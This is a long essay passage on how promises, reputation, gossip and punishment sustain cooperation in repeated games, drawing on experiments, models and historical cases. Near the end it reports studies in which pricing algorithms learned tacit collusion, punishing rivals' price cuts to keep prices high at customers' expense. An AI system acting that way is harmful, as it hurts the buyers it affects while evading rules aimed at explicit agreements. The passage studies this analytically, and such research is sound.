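If people cooperate in repeated games out of concern for their partners, generous people should cooperate more. Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014), in *Who Cooperates in Repeated Games*, tested this with 278 of the Boston students who had played the games in which one move in eight went wrong. After the games, each student could share $6 with a stranger who would otherwise get nothing. Just under half gave something, and the average gift was $1.07.

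In the game with the smallest gains from cooperation, which the researchers thought had no cooperative equilibrium, students who gave money cooperated about 16 percentage points more often than those who gave none. In the games where cooperation could be an equilibrium, the estimated difference was about 4 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Students who gave nothing were, if anything, slightly less likely to defect throughout. Most students said that earning points in the long run was a stronger reason for cooperating than helping their partner, doing the right thing or avoiding upsetting anyone.

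This is good evidence that repeated games can produce cooperation without much kindness, but weaker evidence about good faith, because nobody owed the stranger anything. A student who keeps all $6 might still be scrupulous about debts. The contrast between the games is also a little uncertain, because it became statistically significant only when Dreber and colleagues controlled for students' age, gender and other characteristics.

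### Single games between strangers

People who play a dilemma once with each of a series of strangers soon stop cooperating. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, found that cooperation in such games fell close to zero. When the game lasted a minute and players could change their moves at any moment, the typical rate of mutual cooperation was about 90 per cent. With eight separate rounds, it was less than half that. This seems to support the strategic view, because a player who can respond at once leaves a cheat almost no time to profit.

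But the decline in single games could occur because people learn that they gain by cheating, or because they learn that others cheat, which would lead norm followers to stop cooperating too. The results from Northwestern favour the second explanation, at least for the minority who would return a partner's cooperation if they could be sure of it.

So the rate of cooperation in single games doesn't reliably measure how many people would keep faith. Distrust can lower it and confusion can raise it, as may have happened when people cooperated with the computer in the experiment by Duffy and colleagues.

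### What a promise adds

None of the players so far had promised anything, whereas Anna and Ben have agreed to swap. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, studied a game much closer to theirs. The first player could stay out, which gave both players $5, or trust the second. The second player could then either keep $14 and leave the first with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die, which gave the first player $12 unless it came up one. A first player who ended up with nothing couldn't tell whether the other had cheated or the die had come up one, much as Ben couldn't tell whether Anna had cheated or the post had lost her book.

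Each person played only once. Without messages, 44 per cent of second players chose to roll. When they could first send the other player a written message, 67 per cent rolled. Raising the payoff for staying out from $5 to $7 made trust less attractive, but messages from second players still increased the share who rolled from 25 to 49 per cent. Messages from the first player to the second made no real difference, so contact alone wasn't enough to make second players more likely to roll.

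Among second players who could send messages, 79 per cent of those who promised to roll did so, compared with 33 per cent of those who didn't promise. That gap probably exaggerates the effect of promising, because people who already mean to roll may be more likely to promise. The overall increase avoids this problem because it compares everyone who could send a message with everyone who couldn't. People also didn't keep their word just to impress the experimenters. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a repeat of the experiment with a double-blind procedure, meant to remove any worry about how an outsider would judge the choices, and the results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals.

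Charness and Dufwenberg explain their results by guilt aversion, a dislike of letting people down. Let τ be the chance of a roll that, in the second player's opinion, the first player expects. A first player who trusts someone then expects about 10τ dollars, because a roll is worth $10 on average. The second player saves $4 by not rolling but feels guilt worth γ × 10τ, where γ is their sensitivity to guilt. They will roll if

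10γτ > 4, or γτ > 0.4.

Someone with a γ of 0.6 would roll only if they thought the other player was at least two-thirds confident that they would. A promise can therefore lead a person to roll even if they don't care about promises as such, because it raises the other player's expectations. Second players who rolled did tend to believe that the first player expected more of them. But they may have believed this because they meant to roll and assumed that others could guess it.

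*Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008) separates the effect of a person's promise from the effect of the expectations it creates. Pairs of students in the German city of Jena exchanged messages before a draw decided which of them would choose whether to roll. In half the pairs, the chooser then got a new partner and could read the messages this person had exchanged with someone else. The new partner didn't know about the switch, so they expected as much as if the chooser had made the promise.

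| Share who rolled | Same partner | New partner, who had received a promise | New partner, who had received none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooser had made a promise | 73% | 54% | 52% |
| Chooser had made no promise | 52% | 54% | 56% |

Choosers believed that the partners in the first two columns expected almost the same of them, but they were much more likely to roll when they had promised that partner themselves. Someone else's promise made no visible difference. Vanberg concludes that people want to keep their word for its own sake.

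This conclusion doesn't seem to hold for every kind of promise. When later experimenters let only one side send a message, people who had made a promise honoured other people's promises almost as often as their own (70 and 74 per cent of the time), which fits guilt aversion better. Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) also found that people behave better when the person they promised expects more. Vanberg's pairs sent messages back and forth, and either person could end up with the power to choose, so many of their exchanges amounted to an agreement. Anna and Ben's letters are more like an agreement than a one-way assurance. The two explanations are also compatible. *Promises, Expectations, and Social Cooperation* reports evidence that people feel bound by a promise even if nobody expects them to keep it, dislike disappointing expectations even if they promised nothing, and especially dislike disappointing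 expectations they created by promising.

Woike and Kanngiesser (2019), in *Most People Keep Their Word Rather Than Their Money*, studied promises that had no strategic purpose. They offered American online workers either 5 cents outright or 15 cents if they promised to return 5 cents at the end of a survey. When the money was due, the workers learned that nobody would force them to pay. Among those who took the larger sum, 95 per cent of the people who had typed "I promise" paid, compared with 74 per cent of those who had only been asked to return the money and 33 per cent of those who had been free to return whatever they liked.

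Larger stakes weakened the effect only slightly. When workers could take $2 and promise to return $1, 89 per cent of those who understood the task kept the promise, while only 11 per cent of those who had made no promise returned that much. A dollar is still a small temptation, and anyone who doubted they would keep the promise could have taken the smaller sum. Even so, a purely self-interested person would have promised and then kept the full $2. Most who paid said they had an obligation or had made a deal.

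Other people guessed that 58 per cent of workers, on average, had kept the written promise to return 5 cents, which was much lower than the actual share. The landlords in Oregon had similarly underestimated one another.

### What a name changes

Calling the book swap a trade or a favour wouldn't change the payoffs, but it might change what people do. In *The Name of the Game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004), Stanford students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. About two-thirds cooperated in the first round when the experimenters called it the "Community Game", and about a third when they called it the "Wall Street Game". Dormitory advisers had picked out students they thought especially likely to cooperate or defect, but their opinions hardly predicted what the students did. Trainee pilots in Israel responded to similar names in much the same way.

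Because the game had several rounds, even a selfish student might have cooperated more under the "community" name, expecting a partner who would return the favour. The higher cooperation therefore doesn't by itself show that the word makes people care more about each other.

In *Social Framing Effects*, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012) had people play the prisoner's dilemma only once, so they had no future rounds to gain from. When both players moved at the same time, more people cooperated if the game was called the "Community Game" than if it was called the "Stock Market Game". When one player moved first and the other could see the move, the name no longer mattered. The name seems to have affected cooperation by changing what players expected of each other.

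That is a problem for the view that a name can make people kinder, but selfishness doesn't explain it either. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, expectations can change behaviour only among people who want to cooperate with cooperators, as Bicchieri's norm followers do. Dreber and colleagues add that names and descriptions seem to affect gifts to strangers less than play in the prisoner's dilemma. This makes sense if names mostly change expectations, since someone giving money away doesn't have to guess what the recipient will do.

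### Fines and threats

If people behaved well only out of self-interest, a penalty for bad conduct should never make their conduct worse. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes kept staff waiting by collecting their children late. When six of the centres introduced a small fine for lateness, late arrivals there roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

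Two explanations fit the figures. One is that parents had felt obliged to be on time, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Dropping the fine then just made the service free. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest an explanation that doesn't involve conscience. Before the fine, parents may have worried that the centre would do something worse if they were often late. They learned from the fine that it wouldn't, and they still knew this after it dropped the fine.

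In *Detrimental Effects of Sanctions on Human Altruism*, Fehr and Rockenbach (2003) had strangers play a game once, so nobody could learn how a partner might react later. An investor sent money to a second player, the experimenters tripled it, and the second player decided how much to return. Investors said how much they wanted back, and some could threaten a fine if they got less. Second players returned the smallest share to investors who made the threat and the largest to investors who could have made it but didn't. The threat reduced returns most when the investor also asked for an unfair share.

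Self-interest can't explain this result, because a selfish player would have returned nothing without the threat and perhaps something with it. Good faith is one alternative, but people may also have returned more without the threat because they felt trusted, or less with it because they resented being bullied.

Later reviews don't support a general rule that penalties backfire. *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012) surveyed fifty experiments and found that incentives often weakened people's moral or generous motives but sometimes strengthened them. *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011) combined many experiments on social dilemmas and found that punishment increased cooperation on average. A threat is most likely to do harm when people already had other reasons to behave well and the penalty is too small to replace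 them. If Ben wrote to Anna that he would charge her 50 pence for any torn page she failed to mention, she might well conclude that telling him about a tear was worth only 50 pence.

### When one act has two motives

These experiments classify people by what they do when one reason for cooperating disappears, which can be misleading when someone has two reasons. Suppose that Anna's sensitivity to the norm, k in Bicchieri's formula, is 1/2. If Ben posts his book and she keeps hers, he loses 3, so her payoff falls by 1.5, from 5 to 3.5. She therefore cheats in a single swap, because 3.5 is still more than the 3 she would get by posting her book.

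Now suppose that the continuation probability δ is 0.4 and Ben uses the grim trigger. If Anna cared only about books, she would still cheat, because honesty would pay only if δ were at least 1/2. But with her mild dislike of cheating, a breach gains her only 0.5 this month, and honesty is the better plan when

δ ≥ (3.5 − 3)/(3.5 − 1) = 0.2.

So she posts her book. She would keep it if she lost either her scruples or the prospect of future swaps, and it makes no sense to ask which is her real motive.

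Reuben and Suetens would classify this Anna as a reputation builder, since she cooperates only if play continues. Some of the people they put in that group may have been like her. The chance of another round was 60 per cent, and a purely selfish pair would have needed about 61 per cent to sustain cooperation, so even a slight reluctance to cheat could have been enough to sustain it.

The opposite mistake is also possible. If k were 1 and δ were 0.75, either motive alone would be enough. Anna would repay Ben in the last round and look like a person of principle, even though she also had a selfish reason to post her book in every earlier month.

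If Ben knows that δ is 0.4 and sees Anna post her book month after month, he can reasonably infer that she isn't entirely selfish, as long as she understands her own interests. But he still can't tell whether her k is 1/2 or 1, so he doesn't know whether he could trust her with the last book.

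## When reputation among many partners rewards trustworthiness

A stranger who deals with Anna only once knows even less about her than Ben does and can't punish her afterwards, but can tell other people how she behaved. If her next partner is likely to hear about it, Anna may have a selfish reason to be honest with people she will never meet again.

### A seller whose record buyers can see

Suppose Anna starts selling second-hand books by post. Each customer sends the money first and buys only once. If she posts a sound book, she and the customer each gain 1. If she posts a worthless one, she gains 2 and the customer loses 1. If the customer doesn't order, neither gains anything.

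Economists call this a trust game. Kreps (1990) used one in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* to explain what a firm's good name is worth. The game resembles a prisoner's dilemma in which only one side can cheat. Once a customer has paid, Anna does better by sending a worthless book. A customer who foresees this won't order, so both get 0 instead of 1.

Now suppose every customer can see Anna's record and orders only if she has never cheated anyone. If δ is the chance of another order, she can expect 1/(1 − δ) from staying honest and 2 from cheating the current customer. Honesty is at least as good when δ ≥ 1/2. When δ is 0.75, honesty brings her 4.

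Customers can punish her without making a sacrifice, because anyone who expects a worthless book does best by keeping their money. But somebody has to spread the news. With δ at 0.75, later customers have to hear of at least one breach in three, the same proportion of fakes that Ben had to spot when he was her only partner.

Anna will be tempted to cheat her last customer before she retires. Kreps saw that a firm can avoid this problem because its name can outlive its owner. If Anna trades as Hill Books, she can sell the name when she retires, but only if she hasn't cheated her customers. With δ at 0.75, a clean name is worth up to 4 to a successor who couldn't otherwise attract customers. Anna would gain only 1 by cheating her last customer, so she stays honest if she can sell the name for more than that. Customers can then rely on Hill Books without knowing its owner's character.

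### When only the victim knows

Records like these aren't always available. Suppose a club pairs its members at random each month for an anonymous book swap, so each member knows only what happened in their own swaps. Michihiro Kandori showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) that even such a group can sustain cooperation. Members send their books until a partner fails to send one, and from then on they send none. Cheating then spreads through what game theorists call contagion. If Anna cheats Ben, he cheats his next partner, who cheats someone else, and eventually someone cheats Anna.

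With the payoffs of the original swap and δ at 0.75, Anna can expect 12 from honesty. Her expected payoff from cheating depends on how long the contagion takes to get back to her.

| Members in the club | Anna's expected total if she starts cheating | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | Yes |
| 4 | 10.7 | Yes |
| 6 | 11.8 | Barely |
| 8 | 12.6 | No |

Larger clubs need more patient members, but the patience required rises slowly. Wolitzky (2022) points out in *Cooperation in Large Societies* that the number of people affected grows exponentially at first, so the required patience depends on the logarithm of the group's size.

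Another problem is that Ben may not want to pass the cheating on. If he is patient and thinks that only one other member has started cheating, he may do better by posting his book, which slows the contagion. Kandori could rule this out only for games in which a player loses a lot by cooperating with a cheat. As Pei (2023) explains in *Lecture 16*, Glenn Ellison solved the problem in 1994 by making the punishment milder. Each month a public random event may trigger an amnesty, after which everybody cooperates again. Ellison set the chance of an amnesty so that honest members have just enough reason not to start cheating. Members who have met a cheat then prefer to carry on the punishment, because one more cheat makes less difference when others are already cheating.

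This is an odd foundation for good faith. The threat against Anna works only because Ben is willing to punish her by cheating a stranger who has done nothing wrong.

It is also fragile, because without amnesties a single lost parcel would eventually end all cooperation in the club. Ellison's version can survive rare, random mistakes. But Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) proved in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* that a few members who always cheat make cooperation impossible in large anonymous groups, however patient the other members are. Suppose each of 10,000 members has a 1 per cent chance of being someone who always cheats. About 100 members will be, and the rest of the club will behave in much the same way whether there are 100 or 101. An ordinary member can therefore cheat too, with almost no effect on how others treat them. Since every ordinary member is in this position, nearly all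 of them defect.

Letting members see one another's names doesn't help much if the club is so large that the same two people rarely meet again. In an earlier version of the paper, *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (2020), Sugaya and Wolitzky note that a community can split into smaller groups, but its members then give up some profitable trades. Gossip is a better remedy. If Anna's partners tell her what they think of everyone else in the club, she receives more information as the club grows, and Wolitzky reports that cooperation becomes possible again under fairly mild conditions.

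### Telling a justified refusal from a selfish one

Gossip has to convey the right facts. Suppose members know whether each person posted or kept their book in every past swap, but not who their partner was. Anna gains 2 by cheating an honest partner, so to deter her, a record of posting has to be worth at least 2 more to her in future than a record of keeping. But she should also be willing to keep her book when she meets a known cheat, or cheats will have nothing to fear. She loses only 1 by posting to a cheat, so a record of posting must be worth at most 1 more than a record of keeping, which contradicts the first requirement.

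Wolitzky's general result is that records of a person's own moves can't sustain cooperation when people gain more by cheating a cooperator than they lose by cooperating with a cheat (g > ℓ), except in delicate equilibria where people are indifferent between their options. Cooperation can be sustained if the record also shows what Anna's partners did, because others can then excuse her for refusing to cooperate with a cheat.

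Biologists study the same problem under the name "indirect reciprocity", in which people help those who have helped others. Observers judge each act, and their verdict becomes the reputation of the person who acted. Three rules of judgment illustrate why it matters how observers judge.

| What Anna does | Scoring | Simple Standing | Stern Judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with a good partner | Good | Good | Good |
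| Defects against a good partner | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Cooperates with a bad partner | Good | Good | Bad |
| Defects against a bad partner | Bad | Good | Good |

Under Scoring, anyone who refuses to help a cheat loses their own good reputation. The other two rules avoid this. They belong to the "leading eight", which Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa found in 2004 by searching 4,096 combinations of a rule for acting and a rule for judging. In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) describe what the eight have in common. Good people keep their reputation by cooperating with each other and lose it by defecting against someone good. They can refuse to help a bad person without losing their reputation, and a bad person can regain a good reputation by cooperating with a good one. Most of this fits how people behave, but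 the evidence is mixed on whether they excuse justified refusals.

Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, tested 1,048,576 combinations in the prisoner's dilemma, stag hunts and chicken. A group of 1,024 was both highly cooperative and hard for other strategies to invade. In all of them, people in good standing cooperate with the good but not the bad, and observers approve of exactly the conduct that the rule for acting prescribes. Only two of the leading eight are consistent in this way, one of them Stern Judging. Simple Standing is not, because its followers refuse to help the bad but approve of anyone who does. People who cooperate with everyone therefore stay in good standing, and in some stag hunts they can displace people who refuse to help the bad.

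Inconsistency does less harm in the prisoner's dilemma, where Peña and colleagues found all of the leading eight stable. But inconsistency matters if a community uses one moral code for many kinds of dealings, as most communities probably do. The only systems that were stable in all three kinds of game also included contrition, in which people with a bad reputation make amends by cooperating with everybody, even others with a bad reputation.

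A code can be consistent without being decent. Another of the consistent systems resembles an honour culture, in which people who have lost standing regain it by defecting against their next partner, and observers approve. This system does well in stag hunts and chicken, but not in every prisoner's dilemma.

A simpler way to make refusals clear is to let people decline to trade. If Anna expects an honest swap, she gains nothing by declining it, so observers don't need to know why she turned someone down. Wolitzky reports that with this option, records of people's own acts are enough to sustain cooperation. Declining also suits good faith better, because Anna can refuse to deal with a known cheat without promising a book she never means to send.

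### Mistakes and gaps in what people know

Real observers misjudge people and miss things. The usual model for studying this is the donation game, in which one person can pay a cost c to give another a larger benefit b. When nobody makes mistakes, Stern Judging can sustain cooperation whenever b is greater than c. Glynatsi and colleagues derived the exact condition with errors:

b/c > 1/((1 − x)(1 − y)(1 − 2z))

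Here x is the chance that observers mistake a refusal to help for help, y is the chance that someone who means to help fails to, and z is the chance that observers reach the wrong verdict for some other reason. The benefit must be at least 1.23 times the cost if all three are 5 per cent, and at least 1.54 times the cost if all three are 10 per cent. As z approaches a half, no benefit is large enough.

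Missing information about how people act doesn't always make cooperation harder to sustain. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) compares two kinds of missing information. In one, observers see only some acts, and a person keeps their old reputation until somebody sees them act again. If observers see one act in four, Anna is a quarter as likely to get a bad name for any given refusal, but the bad name lasts four times as long. The two effects cancel, so the condition for cooperation doesn't change.

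In the other kind of gap, people sometimes can't find out a partner's reputation. If they can with probability q, cooperation requires qb to be greater than c, where b is the benefit of cooperation and c is its cost. When the benefit is three times the cost, people have to know their partner's reputation more than a third of the time. They should also treat strangers as good, which Kim and Murase compare to the presumption of innocence.

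The result about unseen acts assumes that people stay in the community long enough for their reputations to affect them, and that everyone shares the same opinion of each person. When people form separate opinions from what they happen to see, they may disagree about who deserves help, so a refusal that one person considers justified may look selfish to another. If opinions are completely independent, no rule for judging others can keep a whole population cooperating.

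In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six language models from 2024 and 2025 played several social dilemmas for their own gain. On a scale from 0 (all defect) to 1 (all cooperate), they scored 0.59 when they met the same partner repeatedly, but 0.32 when they changed partners and could see each new partner's record. The score fell to 0.23 when they could also see how the partner's own past partners had behaved, though in theory this information should help.

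### Why an undeserved reputation wears away

Suppose Anna's customers think she may be a seller who would never send a worthless book. A self-interested Anna gains by imitating such a seller, much as she gained by imitating a tit-for-tat player in the 1982 model. But the post damages some parcels, so a customer who gets a ruined book can't be sure what she sent.

The better Anna's reputation, the less one ruined book damages it. Suppose 10 per cent of an honest seller's parcels arrive ruined, compared with 30 per cent from a seller who sometimes cheats. If customers are 99 per cent sure that Anna is honest, one ruined book lowers their confidence only to 97 per cent. This tempts her to cheat occasionally and blame the post. But if she does so and thirty books in a hundred orders arrive ruined, customers who know the whole record would put the chance that she is honest at about one in 50,000.

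Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson proved in 2004 that, under fairly general conditions, a self-interested seller can't keep a reputation for unconditional honesty forever if customers see her conduct only imperfectly. Either she gives in to temptation often enough for customers to work out that she is self-interested, or they have already worked it out. Her reputation may still last for years and earn her a good deal of money. It can even last indefinitely if customers think the business may have changed hands since they last formed an opinion, because then they always have something new to learn about the owner.

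This partly supports Gauthier against Binmore, who doubted that people could recognise an honest disposition. They can recognise one after enough dealings, even if a single dealing reveals almost nothing. But a great many customers may have bought from a cheat by the time they are sure he is one.

### How looking honest can make an expert act badly

A concern for reputation can also push people away from honest conduct, as Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki showed in 2003. Their example is a mechanic whose customers can't tell what their cars need.

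Suppose that half of all cars need a new engine and the other half need only a tune-up. The right repair is worth 1 to a customer and the wrong one costs them 2. An honest mechanic shares her customers' gains and losses, so she wants to do the right repair. A dishonest one replaces every engine. Later customers can see which repairs a mechanic has done but not whether the cars needed them. At first, they think there is a one-in-four chance that she is dishonest. They will hire her as long as they think that chance is at most two in three and expect her to do the right repair if she is honest.

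An honest mechanic replaces half the engines she sees and a dishonest one replaces them all, so each replacement doubles the odds that a mechanic is dishonest. The odds start at 1 to 3, and three replacements in a row raise them to 8 to 3. Customers then think the mechanic is 73 per cent likely to be dishonest, and they stop coming.

Suppose an honest mechanic has replaced two engines that needed replacing, and a third car also needs a new engine. If she replaces it, she gets 1 now and nothing afterwards. If she does a useless tune-up instead, she loses 2 now but proves that she isn't the kind who replaces every engine. She can then serve customers honestly for as long as they keep coming, which is worth δ/(1 − δ). The tune-up is better for her whenever δ is above 3/4.

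The customer can work this out too, and won't hire someone who will do a tune-up whatever the car needs. So two engine replacements are already enough to ruin her. The same reasoning applies to the second replacement and then to the first, so nobody hires her. If customers knew nothing about her past work, she would repair each car properly, and they would hire her.

The bookseller doesn't have this problem, because her customers can see whether the book they received was sound. The mechanic's record shows repairs that could be honest or dishonest, and the honest repair is the one that looks bad. The problem is less severe when the same customer keeps coming back and can learn from how the car runs. It also depends on dishonest mechanics never doing tune-ups, since one tune-up wouldn't prove a mechanic honest if dishonest mechanics sometimes did them too.

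Customers have reason to be suspicious. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023) describe experts who sell more than the customer needs, such as a mechanic who replaces a filter that only needs cleaning. But customers also suspect honest experts. The Conversation's *How getting a second opinion can stop you being ripped off* notes that a mechanic who gives a genuine quote for expensive parts may lose the customer, who leaves thinking the mechanic is dodgy.

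*How Do Consumers Motivate Experts*, a study of vehicle emission tests in California, found that drivers were 30 per cent more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Garages therefore had a reason to please customers, and an inspector who reported every fault accurately would have lost business. As in the mechanic's trap, customers rewarded something other than good faith, though this case is weaker because drivers may have wanted a pass whatever they thought of the inspector's honesty.

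### Diamond dealers and medieval merchants

In 1992 the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein described how New York's diamond dealers had largely opted out of ordinary contract law. They agreed to large sales with a handshake and took disputes to arbitrators at the Diamond Dealers Club instead of the courts. The club kept the proceedings secret if the loser paid. If the loser didn't pay, it could post the dealer's name in its trading hall and notify diamond exchanges around the world. Dealers nearing retirement also had a reason to stay honest, because they could pass a good name on to a son or daughter in the trade, much as Anna could sell the name of Hill Books.

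Dealers had reasons besides reputation to be trustworthy. New York courts would enforce the club's awards, so a dealer who ignored one risked legal action as well as gossip. Barak Richman, another legal scholar, has stressed that the trade also relied heavily on family ties and on religious communities that could withhold more than business from a cheat.

The best-known historical case is more disputed. Avner Greif studied letters from eleventh-century Jewish merchants, known as the Maghribi traders, who relied on agents in distant Mediterranean ports to sell their goods. An agent could easily pocket some of the proceeds. Greif argued that the merchants kept agents honest by sharing news of their conduct and refusing, as a group, to employ anyone who had cheated one of them. He also thought they would excuse an agent who cheated a known cheat. If so, they had their own way of distinguishing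 justified defection from selfish defection.

Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie challenged this account in 2012. They argued that the letters contain little evidence of collective boycotts, and that the merchants used courts and often did business with people outside the group. Greif replied that they had misread the documents and that lawsuits played only a small part in relations with agents. Both sides accept that the merchants cared about their reputations, but they disagree about whether the whole community would shun a cheat or whether he mainly had to fear the victim, the victim's friends and a judge. Judging by the surviving letters, the Maghribi traders seem more likely to have relied on a mixture of private reputation and law than on either alone, which makes them a shaky example of trade without courts.

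The theory suggests what to look for, though it doesn't settle the matter. Acemoglu and Wolitzky observe in *Sustaining Cooperation* that the threat of exclusion works well in small groups whose members can see accurately what each person does. A boycott among merchants in several ports would have needed letters that promptly reported misconduct and explained who had wronged whom.

### Shared pastures, schools and wells

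A trader can refuse to deal with a cheat, but herders who share a pasture can't easily exclude a neighbour who grazes too many cows. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied groups that had nonetheless avoided Hardin's tragedy of the commons, some for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let each villager send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. A local official fined anyone who sent more and could keep half the fine, so he had a selfish reason to enforce the rule.

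Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tended to have clear boundaries, rules suited to local conditions, and monitors who answered to the people using the resource. Those people could also help change the rules. Penalties usually started small and rose with repeated offences, so someone who had made a mistake or had a bad year could return to good standing. A later review of about ninety studies by Michael Cox and colleagues found these principles fairly well supported, though it is hard to tell how many a group needs or how far they apply to something as large as an ocean fishery.

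The theoretical paper *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022) also concludes that a large group can't sustain voluntary contributions to a public good if some members never contribute, even if it rewards contributors. It may succeed if it can penalise non-contributors, as Törbel's official could.

A study of rural Kenya by Edward Miguel and Mary Kay Gugerty, discussed by Wolitzky, helps to separate fear of penalties from goodwill. Miguel and Gugerty found that more ethnically mixed areas had less school funding and worse-kept wells, and that school committees there put less pressure on parents who were behind with their fees. One explanation is that people care more about their own group, and another is that they find it easier to shame or punish its members.

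In an experiment in Kampala, Uganda, people gave no more to members of their own group than to others when the recipient couldn't see who was giving, but gave members of their own group substantially more when the recipient could. This looks like concern for reputation, although some people may also feel a stronger obligation when the other person knows who they are.

### Online ratings

An online marketplace has far more members than any village, and most pairs trade only once. Sites such as eBay therefore keep the records that Kandori's anonymous players lacked. Buyers pay more to sellers with good records. In a field experiment by Paul Resnick and colleagues, buyers paid about 8 per cent more for vintage postcards when an established eBay seller offered them under his usual name than when he offered matching ones under new names.

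The ratings also have to be honest. When buyers and sellers on eBay could rate each other, a buyer who complained risked a bad rating in return. Wolitzky cites a study of transactions in 2006 and 2007 which found that sellers often waited for the buyer's rating and then quickly posted their own, especially when both were negative. Buyers who expected retaliation had a selfish reason not to report a bad seller, even though a report would have helped later customers. In 2008 eBay changed the system so that only sellers received ratings.

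A cheat can also abandon a bad name and come back under a new one. If newcomers were treated as well as established members, a bad record wouldn't hurt a cheat, so a site that can't check identities has to make starting over unattractive. Suppose Anna can cheat Ben, leave, and immediately find a partner who knows nothing about her. With the payoffs of the monthly swap and δ at 0.75, she gains by cheating and leaving if new partners cooperate from the start or after one month. If every new pair spends its first two months without an honest swap, she stays with Ben, because cheating and leaving brings her about 11.4 and staying brings her 12.

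New sellers often accept lower prices until they build a record, which has much the same effect. Honest newcomers also bear this cost, because buyers can't yet tell them from cheats using new names.

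## Cooperation that exploits a partner or wrongs outsiders

Ratings and boycotts give people a reason to deal honestly with their partners, and can work among thieves as well as booksellers. Partners who cooperate can greatly harm people outside the game.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the story, the police have arrested Tanya and Cinque for robbing a bank. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can get only token sentences for possessing firearms. The entry mentions that some people read the game as a choice between selfishness and socially desirable altruism. That reading suits its other example, the swap of coloured caps, because the swap affects nobody else, but it doesn't suit the robbers, whose loyalty to each other comes at the bank's expense.

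Suppose Tanya and her partner promised each other before the robbery that neither would talk. If Tanya confesses to go free, she breaks her promise for her own gain, and it would be odd to call this good faith just because it helps the bank. If she confesses because she thinks she owes the bank the truth, and would have done so without the prosecutor's offer, she makes the same move for a much better reason.

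### A cartel of two firms

Suppose two firms are the only sellers of heating oil in a town, and their payoffs are the same as Anna's and Ben's. If they compete, they earn 1 each. If they collude to keep prices high, they earn 3 each, a gain of 2. A firm that undercuts the other earns 5 and leaves its rival with nothing. Customers lose 6 when both prices are high. They lose 3 when only one firm undercuts, because its price is still higher than it would be under full competition.

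| | Both firms' earnings | Customers' loss | Total for the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep prices high | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| One undercuts the other | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Both compete | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The firms together gain 4 by colluding, and their customers lose 6. Nobody gains the other 2, because some customers buy less oil and put up with a cold house.

Keeping the price high is cooperation between the firms and undercutting is defection, but undercutting is an improvement for the town. How to judge it depends on w, the weight of a customer's loss compared with a firm's gain. Collusion is worse than competition when 6 − 6w is less than 2, which means w is above 2/3. Undercutting a colluding rival raises the weighted total when 5 − 3w is more than 6 − 6w, which means w is above 1/3. Turner's definition requires a defection to lower the group's weighted total, so the firm that undercuts is a defector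 only if its customers count for less than a third as much as the firms.

The two firms might also be completely open with each other, sharing their accounts and giving notice of every price change. They would then meet most of the requirements of good faith between partners while deceiving every customer who believed they were competing.

### High prices without an agreement

Firms can sometimes reach cartel prices without an agreement. According to *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026), Calvano and colleagues first demonstrated this in 2020 with pricing programs that used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method for learning which actions bring the most reward over time. When the programs competed, they learned to reward high prices and punish price cuts, and they kept prices above the competitive level. Nobody had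 programmed them to do this, and they exchanged no messages.

It was less clear how quickly and reliably this happens. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, simulated two identical firms with a more advanced learning method and found that they could reach collusive prices within 50,000 rounds. In 36 per cent of his simulations, the programs learned punishments that made a one-round price cut unprofitable. Where the punishments were too weak for that, the gain from a price cut was typically only a few hundredths of a per cent. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes how programs can also reach high prices through statistical mistakes, without any punishment.

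There is evidence from real markets too. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports that in German towns with two competing petrol stations, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. We would expect this if the programs were reacting to each other. Most of the research covers markets with two sellers, though, and collusion is harder to sustain with more.

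The law has trouble with this kind of cooperation because it mainly targets explicit agreements. Some American proposals would ban pricing algorithms, while others would ban communication between them. A ban on communication wouldn't have stopped the programs that Calvano and colleagues studied, since each needed only the other's prices. A manager who installs such a program has made no promise to a rival and may not have lied to anyone. Whether the manager wrongs the customers depends on what a seller owes a buyer, which we can't determine from the sellers' payoffs.

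### Truces in the trenches

Some cooperation at outsiders' expense is easier to admire. During the First World War, British and German soldiers in many parts of the Western Front avoided killing one another when they could. Axelrod describes these truces in *Excerpts from The Evolution of Cooperation*, using the sociologist Tony Ashworth's research into soldiers' diaries and letters. Some truces began because both sides fetched their rations at the same hour, and others began during weather too bad for fighting. When the army punished soldiers who shouted across to the enemy to arrange truces, soldiers found ways to cooperate without words. One British gun fired at the same spot at seven every evening, and some Germans crawled out beforehand to watch the shell burst.

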